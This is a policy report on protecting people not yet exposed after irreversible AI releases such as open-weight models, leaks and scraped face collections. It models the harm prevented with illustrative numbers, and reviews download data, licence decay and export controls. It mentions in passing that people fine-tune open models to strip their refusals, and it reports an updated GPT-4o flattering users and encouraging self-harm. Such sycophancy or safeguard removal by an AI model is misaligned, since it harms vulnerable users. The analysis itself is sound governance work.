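# Protecting people not yet exposed after an irreversible AI release

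## What makes an AI release irreversible, and who can still be protected?

A release is irreversible when no one can recover or disable all the copies. The usual example in artificial intelligence (AI) is a model whose developer has posted its files online for anyone to download. Stolen models, research results that help attackers as well as defenders, and collections of face images taken from websites can spread in the same way.

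Most work on AI risk deals with questions that arise before a release, such as how to test a model, who can use it early, and whether to publish it at all. Work on the time after a release is smaller and has no established name. It is spread across privacy law, biosecurity, software security and research on how societies adapt to new technology, but all of it concerns how much protection is still possible, and for whom, once copies are out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough once a model is public, and calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

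### Why a developer can withdraw one model and not another

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer sets them by training, a long computation over large amounts of text or images, and stores them in ordinary files. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Copying the files costs only as much as a large download.

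A hosted model's weights, the files needed to run it, stay private, and people use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers. If the developer puts the weights online, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Several arrangements lie in between, such as letting customers adapt a model without receiving it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important boundary at the moment the weights become public. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, watch for abuse, close an account or shut the system down. Afterwards, the model runs on other people's machines, where the developer can do none of this.

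Withdrawing a hosted model can take minutes. Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, according to Willison (2026). That evening Willison, a programmer, was running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply shortly before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. Anthropic restored access worldwide when the government relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026).

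*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one hosted and one open-weight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. OpenAI can publish a better version, but everyone who has a copy decides whether to install it.

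Deleting a model quickly does not help much either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers deleted their open-weight model WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it, because they had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

People also change the copies. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so that its weights shift towards some new behaviour. A clinic might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered for that purpose. The result is called a derivative, which is a model or dataset made by changing, merging or extracting from an earlier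 one. People often need no special skill to use a derivative, even if making it took some. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run as it is. A recall would therefore have to find the derivatives as well as the original. On Hugging Face alone, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) audited 2,142,823 model repositories for *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*.

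Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They listed five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

- more people can get access
- users can customise the model more freely
- users can adapt and run it on their own hardware
- the developer cannot take access back
- the developer cannot monitor or moderate use

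The same properties also have benefits. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient data to anyone. According to the 2024 paper, a developer working with hosting sites can stop further downloads from those sites, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and they can share those copies directly.

Kapoor and colleagues also argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools, and they found that research at the time was insufficient to do so for most kinds of misuse. Their examples were models like Llama 2. By early 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the 2024 finding is weak evidence about the marginal risk of a current release, though the point about existing copies still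 holds.

### Four kinds of irreversible release

Published weights are the clearest case of an irreversible release, because the developer intends them to be copied. A recent example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that ranked above two leading US hosted models on a blind coding leaderboard in 2026, according to The Next Web. Everyone who downloads the weights has the working model. They range from students to criminal groups, and most mean no harm. Most of those at risk don't use the model, such as a woman whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image or a company whose network an intruder attacks with the model's help.

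Leaked and stolen models are the same kind of files as published weights, but the developer did not agree to general release. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and by March copies were circulating publicly. A thief, unlike a leaker, may keep the only outside copy, so the number of holders can range from one to millions. The potential victims are the same as for published weights, but the danger to them may be greater because closed models are on average more capable and a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that gives a company reason to keep safeguards on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so the evidence on this kind of release comes from leaks.

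A scraped biometric collection holds measurements of people's bodies, usually their faces. For example, the US company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public websites and built a search engine that matches a new picture of a face against them. The copies here are the photographs and the numerical face descriptions that software computes from them. The holders are the scraper and anyone who buys or steals the collection or repeats the scraping. The people at risk are those in the photographs, who may never have used an AI system or known that the collection exists.

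A dual-use finding is a research result that helps both protection and attack, and it spreads as knowledge. In 2005 scientists published the complete genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The sequence helps vaccine research, but it would also help someone trying to rebuild the virus. AI systems now produce dual-use findings themselves, for example when they discover unknown flaws in software. The holders are everyone who has read the result and can act on it. The people at risk are those who could catch the disease or who run the flawed program.

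### Degrees of irreversibility

Some of these releases are harder to undo than others. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) defines an effectively irreversible harm as one where "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". In other words, no one can restore a situation that works as well as the old one soon enough to matter. Duseja is writing about harms such as defamation and false information, but the definition suits releases too. If an employee copies a model onto a drive and the police seize the drive the same day, the release may be reversible.

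Investigators may be able to recover a single known copy of a released AI, but once several copies are in unknown hands, the release can't be recalled. Further copies change little about that, though they may greatly affect who can misuse the AI.

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single ordinary hard drive, so anyone who has a copy has little reason to delete it. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because files move instantly, while a centrifuge is a heavy object that inspectors can find. It concludes that governments should look for control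 in the hardware that runs the models. That inference is reasonable for very large models but weaker for small models that run on a laptop.

A release is also harder to reverse if it is easy to reproduce. If every copy of a face dataset were deleted, a competent programmer could start scraping the same websites the next day. A rival developer might replace a deleted open-weight model with one of similar ability within a year. A published finding is the hardest to remove because its readers remember it and can write it down again.

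The harm from a release can fade even while copies remain. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw become useless once no running system has the flaw. Models also go out of date. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, developers can slow the spread of a dangerous open-weight model by halting downloads, and help make it obsolete by offering a safer replacement. Harm that depends on a person's face is less likely to fade this way, because a face changes slowly and can't be replaced.

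### Holders, exposure and cohorts

After a release, the number of holders who can use the model to do harm can grow, and so can the number of people and systems exposed to that harm. Discussions of open weights often conflate these two groups.

The number of people who hold an ability and the number exposed to it grow at different rates. The ten-thousandth person to download an image model is a new holder, but may expose nobody new if earlier holders could already reach the same victims. A face-search company that adds a million strangers to its collection exposes a million people without adding any holders. Download counts measure how widely an ability has spread, but they are a poor guide to how many people it threatens.

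A policy can also reduce the number of holders while protecting hardly anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in July 2026 about proposals to ban US businesses from using open-weight models. He regards such models as potentially riskier than closed ones, but wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban would not reduce the danger. His argument deserves some weight because he was opposing a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from competitors.

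Exposure begins when something that has been released could be used to harm a particular person or system. This can happen years after the release, and harm may never follow. Exposure requires someone who might misuse the thing to have both the thing and a way to use it against that target. A cohort is a group of people or systems that become exposed in the same period, such as all the children whose first named photograph goes online in 2027.

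A face-search engine can only match a face against pictures it has stored, so it cannot name a child who has no photographs online. That changes when a parent or a sports club posts a captioned team photo of her and a scraper collects it. Until then, she is protected from the engine even if no one deletes any copy of the existing collection.

A message not yet sent is in a similar position. Suppose researchers publish a way to break a common encryption method. An eavesdropper who recorded last year's messages can now read them, and nothing can make them secret again, but new messages can be sent using a different method. The same person may send both the old and new messages, so it makes sense to count messages here rather than people.

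The third example is a system not yet built. A hospital that will install new software next year can choose a version without the published flaw, or one written in a programming language that rules out the whole class of flaw. An operator can also repair an old server so that it is no longer exposed, but an adult whose face is in a collection that others have copied has no comparable remedy.

Some of these people are only temporarily unexposed. Most children will eventually appear in an online photograph, and a policy that delays this by ten years does not prevent their exposure. The delay still has value if it lasts through the years when the child is most vulnerable, or if better defences are developed in the meantime.

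### What a policy can aim for after release

Reversal means trying to restore the situation that existed before the release, through deletion, recall or takedown. It suits hosted models and perhaps leaks that investigators catch early. It can only partly succeed for most irreversible releases, but a takedown that doesn't reverse the release can still do some good. Removing a model from a hosting site puts a significant barrier in front of many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

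A policy can instead aim to reduce new exposures. It can keep more children's pictures out of scrapers' reach, move future messages to sound encryption, or stop misusers from getting a service or material they still need. Such a service or material is a chokepoint if someone can control it. For example, a person with the genome sequence of a dangerous virus still has to obtain the physical DNA, and DNA manufacturers can screen orders.

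The remaining aim is to reduce the harm from each exposure for people whom whatever was released can already reach. Offline backups let a hospital restore its records after an attack without paying a ransom. Vaccine stockpiles limit the damage from an outbreak. Measures like these overlap with hardening, which means making possible targets of misuse more difficult to harm. Hardening can also prevent exposure if it blocks the attack completely.

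Both of these aims depend on time. The preparation window, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its wide availability. A defence that takes three years to install gives little protection to people an attack reaches in the first year.

All three aims can suffer from displacement, the share of prevented harm that returns by another route, such as a mirror site or a substitute model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this the main objection to restricting open weights, arguing that closure on its own moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. The displaced share will vary from case to case, and the objection is weaker where that share is smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most defensive measures work against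 AI-related harm, and many of its examples come from older threats that did not involve AI.

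## How can the remaining protection be measured?

How much protection remains after an irreversible release depends mainly on how many people have not yet been exposed and how much a policy can help them. A policy that starts three months late may have missed half the people it could have helped, or hardly any. The formula below shows why. It is an illustration made for this report, not an established model, and the numbers in the worked cases are invented.

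### A formula for harm prevented

The harm a policy prevents from period T on is the sum, over every period t from T onwards, of:

N(t) × h(t) × r(t) × (1 − d(t))

- N(t) is the number of people newly exposed in period t.
- h(t) is the expected harm to each of them.
- r(t) is the share of that harm the policy would prevent if nobody found a way round it.
- d(t) is displacement, as a share of the prevented harm.

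Suppose 1,000 children become exposed to a face-search engine in one month, and one in ten would be harmed as a result. A policy that keeps photographs out of scrapers' reach would prevent half of those 100 cases, but a rival scraper finds the photographs by another route, and 20 of the 50 cases happen anyway. Displacement is therefore 20/50, or 0.4, and the policy prevents 30 cases.

T is the date a policy starts to work, which may be long after a government announces it. Only marginal harm counts towards h(t). For a software flaw or a broken encryption method, N(t) can count systems or messages instead of people.

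### Two worked cases

In the first case, 100,000 people become exposed in the month after a release, and the number newly exposed then falls by 20% each month, to 80,000, 64,000 and so on. The total approaches 500,000. For simplicity, each person exposed counts as one case of harm. If only one person in a hundred came to harm, every count of cases would be a hundred times smaller, but the percentages would be the same.

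A policy takes effect after month three. By then 244,000 people have been exposed, and 256,000, or 51%, are still unexposed. If r is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the policy prevents 256,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 76,800 cases, or about 15% of all the harm from the release.

In the second case, 100,000 people become newly exposed every month for ten years, 12 million in all. After the same three-month delay, 11.7 million of them, or 97.5%, are still unexposed. The same policy prevents 3.51 million cases, about 29% of the total.

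With these values of r and d, a policy starting on the day of release would prevent 30% of the harm in either case. The delay therefore reduces the achievable protection by about half in the first case and by one fortieth in the second.

This affects the choice between a weak policy that is ready now and a stronger one that takes time to prepare. In the first case the number of people still to be exposed halves about every three months, so it is worth waiting three months at most for a policy that is twice as effective. In the second case it is worth waiting up to five years. (Delaying the release itself is a different decision, because it moves the whole of N(t) to a later date.)

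### Why new exposures fall or stay level

The number of new exposures can fall because of saturation. If a fifth of the people still unexposed in a closed group of 500,000 become exposed each month, new exposures fall because fewer unexposed people are left. New exposures can also fall because of obsolescence, when misusers abandon what was released or the systems it works against go out of use.

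The rate of new exposures stays level when new people or systems keep arriving. Children are born, parents post new photographs, and companies install new servers regardless of how long ago the release happened.

Many real cases are probably a mixture of a closed group and steady exposure. Suppose 20,000 new people join the closed group every month. Monthly new exposures still start at 100,000 and fall, but they now settle at 20,000 instead of zero. Over ten years, 2.8 million people become exposed, 91% of them after month three, and the same late policy prevents about 27% of the harm, which is close to the result for steady exposure. But the first three months look like those of the closed group, with 100,000, 84,000 and 71,200 new exposures compared with 100,000, 80,000 and 64,000. With noisy data, an analyst could not tell the two cases apart after three months, when the decision about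 a policy may be due.

### What is known about adoption of open-weight models

Nobody publishes a count of people newly exposed to open-weight models. The nearest data are counts of downloads and derivatives, which track the people who have the models. These counts can approximate N(t) only where each new misuser creates new victims, as when a student uses an image model to make fake pictures of classmates.

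Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many fine-tuned derivatives a model will have t months after its release. They borrowed an equation that describes how scientific papers gather citations:

derivatives after t months = m × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Here μ (immediacy) sets how soon interest peaks, σ (longevity) how slowly it fades, and λ (fitness) how attractive the model is compared with others. The scaling constant m is 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because Φ rises from 0 to 1, the total can never exceed exp(λ) − 1, so new adoption eventually falls in every curve the equation can produce. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence that actual adoption will do the same.

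The equation also failed to fit 10 of the 50 models with the most derivatives, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers applied the same equation to downloads, which they acknowledge it fits less well. From 20 days of data, they expected DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a count of 24.8 million by May 2026, 16 months after release. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain a fifty-fold gap.

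Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models and report total downloads for some prominent ones at fixed times after release. Subtracting each total from the next gives the new downloads in each period, shown here in millions per 30 days.

| Model | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Days 91–180 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | no figure |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | no figure |
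| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | no figure |

Downloads of GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.1 fell faster than exposure does in the first worked case. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b were roughly level from the second month to the sixth, and downloads of Kimi K2.5 were still rising after three months. Monthly downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking looked steady for three months and then fell by more than two thirds. A government therefore cannot assume a standard curve for the next release, and six months of data cannot show whether downloads eventually stop falling and stay above zero.

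Downloads are also a poor measure of users. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a company's automatic tests can add thousands of downloads without adding a user, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may add only one download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. Models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share, which the researchers attributed to outdated software that keeps loading them. For many of their results, they therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This measures popularity better, but it discards the evidence on long-term use that is most needed to estimate N(t).

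Some old models seem to stay in use. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, years after its release, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Automatic requests probably account for some of the older model's downloads, but others may come from products that were built around it and never changed.

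Counts of derivatives are also uncertain. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, while Hugging Face counts 151,448, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Better measurement need not cover every model, because the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of downloads from Hugging Face (Hugging Face, 2026).

### Old models and old abilities

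Attention to a model fades much faster than downloads of the most popular models. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined comments and proposed changes on the Hugging Face pages of 1.1 million models. Only 8.5% of the models had any, and activity lasted about six weeks on average. Many of the comments came from people who could not get a model to run, so a quiet page may only mean that its users have solved their problems.

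Scientists also stop using older models, though more slowly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, collected 108,514 papers that cite at least one of 62 language models, and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose, peaked and declined. It peaked about four years after release for models released in 2019, and about 18 months after release for those released in 2023. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and found that it was 23% shorter for each later year of release. The estimate leaves out models whose use was still rising.

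This is good evidence that models become obsolete for researchers, who have reason to want the best one available. It is weaker evidence about people who misuse models, because someone who makes fake sexual images may be content with a three-year-old model that has no safeguards.

A model can also become obsolete without the ability it gives becoming obsolete. Choksi and colleagues followed people who run models with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and found that their activity moved to each new release in turn. If misusers do the same, new exposures from each model fall while new exposures from open-weight models as a whole stay level or rise. The first worked case then roughly describes a policy aimed at one model, and the second roughly describes a policy aimed at the ability. Hardening usually targets the ability, since a defence against fake voices or automated break-ins rarely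 depends on which model the attacker chose.

### Displacement as a quantity

To measure displacement, researchers have to count harm in at least two places. Suppose a hosting site removes a model, and the cases traced to that site fall by 1,000 a month. If cases from other sources rise by 400 a month more than they would have otherwise, the displaced share, d, is 0.4. Researchers who looked only at the first site would conclude that the removal prevented 1,000 cases a month instead of 600.

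When d is 1, the policy prevents nothing. A value above 1 means the policy has made things worse, for example by driving users to a site with fewer safeguards. The value can also be negative if the first site's removal of the model leads other sites to remove it too.

The routes are easy to find. Choksi and colleagues report that when Meta turned down some requests for access to Llama 3, people on the model's discussion page pointed one another to re-uploaded copies. In Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, two of the top five are copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022. Neither observation gives a value for d, because neither includes counts of harm before and after a restriction. The 0.4 in the worked cases is not an estimate for removals from hosting sites or for anything else.

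Displacement may also grow as people learn where the substitutes are. Suppose d is 0.4 for the policy's first year and 0.8 afterwards. With falling exposure, the increase hardly matters because most people have become exposed by then, and the policy still prevents nearly 15% of the harm. With steady exposure, the share of harm prevented drops from 29% to about 12%. An evaluation that ended after a year would miss this drop.

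The formula multiplies its terms, so their uncertainties compound. If r is between 0.3 and 0.7 and d is between 0.2 and 0.8, the policy could prevent anywhere from 6% to 56% of the harm among the people it reaches. An evaluator should report this range, because a single figure would imply more precision than anyone has.

### People who are already exposed

The formula so far ignores everyone who became exposed before the policy began. Many of them can come to harm again. A fraudster who has cloned a person's voice can use it next year as well as today. A second term, added for each period, covers them:

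E(t) × g(t) × q(t) × (1 − d(t))

E(t) is the number of people already exposed when period t begins, g(t) is the expected further harm to each of them in that period, and q(t) is the share of that harm the policy prevents. For simplicity, displacement is assumed to be the same as in the first term.

A policy that only prevents new exposures, such as keeping new photographs away from scrapers, has a q of zero. Hardening usually has a positive q. For example, a bank that calls customers back on a known number before making a large transfer also protects customers whose voices a fraudster already has.

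In the first case, 244,000 people became exposed before the policy started. If each of them has a 1% chance of further harm in every month for the next two years, we should expect 58,560 cases. Hardening that halves the risk, again with a displacement of 0.4, prevents about 17,600 of them, in addition to the 76,800 it prevents among people exposed later.

The second term matters more the later a policy starts. In the first case, fewer than 600 people become newly exposed in month 24, while more than 497,000 have already been exposed. By then, almost all the remaining protection is against repeated harm.

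### Leaded petrol

The phase-out of leaded petrol protected later cohorts without cleaning up the lead already released. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and millions of tons went into fuel worldwide before the last country stopped in 2021. As an element, lead does not break down, so much of what came out of exhaust pipes remained in soil and dust. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, found that average blood lead still fell in every country with usable data, though many countries, including Pakistan and Indonesia, had none.

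*Children's Blood Lead Concentrations from 1988 to 2015 in Mexico City* gives the clearest figures by cohort. Researchers recruited five groups of pregnant women between 1987 and 2008 and later tested 1,963 of their children between the ages of one and five. Average blood lead was 9.5 micrograms per decilitre in the first group of children, then 7.2, 4.8, 4.0 and finally 2.0. From the first group to the last, lead in the city's air fell by about 95% and lead in the children's blood by about 79%. One likely reason for the difference is that other sources remained, since about a third of the mothers in the last two groups still used lead-glazed pottery during pregnancy.

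In the United States, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* attributes most of this to removing lead from petrol, and some to reducing it in food and paint. The paper is by people who worked on the regulation, but the fall in blood lead in other countries supports their view.

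The American phase-out of leaded petrol took more than a decade. Petrol contained about 2.2 grams of lead a gallon before 1970, and leaded petrol still contained about 1.0 gram in 1981 and less than 0.1 gram in 1987, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. So r(t) in the formula rose each year, and a child born in 1987 gained more from the policy than one born in 1977. The policy could not undo the harm already done to the earlier children, because lead does severe and long-lasting damage to the nervous system, as *Blood lead levels in children after phase-out of leaded gasoline in Kinshasa* notes.

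The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Lead in soil gradually disperses or ends up under clean earth and concrete, and an engine can burn a gram of it only once. A digital copy does not decay, and its holder can use it any number of times. Stopping the supply of new lead therefore did more to lower the lead in children's blood than stopping new downloads would do to protect people from a model that thousands already have.

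The other difference is that attackers adapt. Lead in children's blood was an unwanted side effect of fuel that drivers bought to make their engines run smoothly. Once refiners could supply such fuel without lead, drivers had little reason to seek out the old kind, so displacement was probably small, and the policy became more effective with time. People who misuse AI want the results of the misuse, so they have a reason to look for a way round each new defence, and r(t) may fall over the years instead of rising.

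The comparison with leaded fuel works better where each new exposure needs a new input, such as a child's first photograph online. Similarly, a child born after the phase-out could breathe in exhaust lead only if someone was still burning leaded fuel. The comparison is weakest for published weights, because a copy downloaded today can harm someone who is not yet born.

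## What can still be controlled once a model's weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every control that depended on the developer running the model. Other companies that run the model can apply some of those controls to their own customers, and governments keep several that never depended on the developer. Each control applies only to certain people, and it protects those not yet exposed only if likely misusers are among the people it applies to.

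| Means of control | After publication | Whose conduct it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer loses it | Customers of companies that run the model for others |
| User bans | The developer loses them | The same customers, until they find another supplier |
| Updates | The developer can publish a fix but can't install it | Holders who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop its own distribution | People who do not yet have a copy |
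| Licences | Remain in force, but are often hard to find | Holders who obey them, or whom someone can identify and sue |
| Hosting sites | Can remove a model or restrict downloads | People who rely on the large sites |
| Commercial inference providers | Can monitor, ban, update and withdraw | Customers who don't run the model themselves |
| Computing power | Governments can restrict sales and rentals | Anyone who needs many advanced chips |
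| Procurement | Governments can refuse to buy | Companies that sell to them |
| Liability | Survives, with many open questions | Developers, modifiers and sellers whom a court can reach |

### Companies that run the model for others

A commercial inference provider runs published models on its own computers and sells access to them. It can do most of what a developer can do with a hosted model, including withdrawing it. Airbnb says it uses a few Chinese models, only through approved US service providers, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. If one of those providers dropped a model, Airbnb could no longer use it through that provider.

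A customer banned by one provider can switch to another or run the model without a provider. Larger models are harder to run independently. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Few people own that many chips, and anyone who rents them leaves a record with a cloud company. A model a hundred times smaller needs 28 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end gaming card.

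Controls on providers and cloud companies could reach many people who would misuse the largest models, but almost nobody who makes fake sexual images with a small model at home. Even large models become easier to run without these companies over time, because programmers compress the weights and chips improve.

The developer can only look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, watching the derivatives people post publicly, and sharing warnings across the industry. These methods can reveal that a kind of misuse is spreading, but they rarely identify who is responsible.

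### How far licences travel

Many open-weight licences forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. Fine-tuning a model does not automatically copy its licence onto the new model's page, so whoever publishes the derivative has to do that. Xu and colleagues used an October 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face to measure how often the restrictions remain visible.

Researchers examined 2,142,823 repositories and extracted 1,033,781 links, each connecting a model to one made from it, for example by fine-tuning, merging or compression. They then identified 1,916 original models with restrictions on use and 133,812 descendants within ten links of them.

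The audit treated licence text that forbids harmful conduct as evidence of restriction. A program gave each licence points for prohibitions such as "must not", references to an acceptable-use policy, harms named close to a prohibition, and membership of a known family of responsible-use licences. It counted a model as restricted if the score passed a threshold. If a page named a standard licence without including its text, the program used the standard text. If there was neither a text nor a recognisable name, it recorded the evidence as missing. The researchers checked the program against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model. Of the licences the program marked as restricted, 96% were also labelled restricted, and it found 91% of all the licences with that label.

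The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share after n steps = 0.5^(n / 1.31)

The fitted curve, which matches the data closely, gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven.

The paper's limit of seven steps comes from another measure, the share of models whose licence status an outsider can work out from public pages. An outsider cannot do this if the licence of the model or an ancestor is missing, or if the model merges others with conflicting terms and its page has too little evidence to settle the conflict. The share was 38% after one step, rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, and then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. Xu and colleagues set the limit at the first step where the share is 20% or less. A cut-off of 10% also gives seven steps and 30% gives six, but 40% gives only one.

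A model with a clear licence that permits everything passes the test although it shows no restriction, which is how 9% can pass after seven steps when only 2.5% are still restricted on the curve. A model can also display a restriction but fail because one of its ancestors has no licence. The seven-step limit is therefore the relevant one for a company that wants to know what it may do with a model. The half-life is more informative for a developer hoping that its ban on malware will reach later users. On that curve, the restricted share drops to 20% after about three steps.

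Missing licences explain much of the loss, but some people also replace a restriction with a permissive licence. This happened in 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, and in 4.5% of merges whose parents were all restricted. Openness alone does not make licence terms disappear. In Python software, where each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form, the average strictness of licences downstream of the strictest packages fell to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 after two steps, then roughly levelled off.

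### Could hosting sites keep the terms visible?

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a hosting site might adopt for models with missing licences. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if all the ancestors with known terms agree, which gave almost the same results as the first. The third requires every model to have a declared licence and assigns a restrictive one by default if there is nothing to inherit. The table gives the average limit, in steps, over 500 runs.

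| Share of missing licences the site deals with | Inherit the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

Licence inheritance does little until enforcement is almost complete, because many models belong to families in which no ancestor has a clear licence. Mandatory declaration avoids this problem by assigning default terms to those models. Part of the improvement is therefore true by definition, since a default label makes a model's status easy to look up even if the original developer wanted different terms.

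The researchers would prefer technology that keeps the licence terms attached to the weights, but acknowledge that it is at an early stage. Either approach would help honest companies comply and make it easier for a site or a court to show that someone broke the terms. Neither would do much to stop someone who has removed a model's safeguards to misuse it and has therefore already decided to ignore the licence.

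### The June 2026 export directive

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much more a government can do while the developer holds the only copy of a model than after its weights are public. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, abroad or in the United States (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

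The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The additional safeguards may also explain the reversal, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the timing.

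The order was effective technically, but its legal basis was weaker. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the department applied the order to all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. An analysis in Lawfare finds it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights never left the United States, and only access to the model crossed a border.

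Published weights cross borders as files, and nobody can switch them off. US export law largely reflects this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule covered certain closed model weights but exempted those that anyone can download. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce the licensing requirement, even for closed weights.

### Proposals against published Chinese models

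Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings as alternatives to a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened to sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

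An older proposal, which the Commerce Department considered in 2025, was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE, this would have effectively banned US companies from using the developers' models without a licence. But the list formally restricts what people may supply to an organisation, so its effect on someone who has already downloaded a model is doubtful. By June 2026 a panel of several departments had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for the list. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Freifeld (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not published names the panel had approved.

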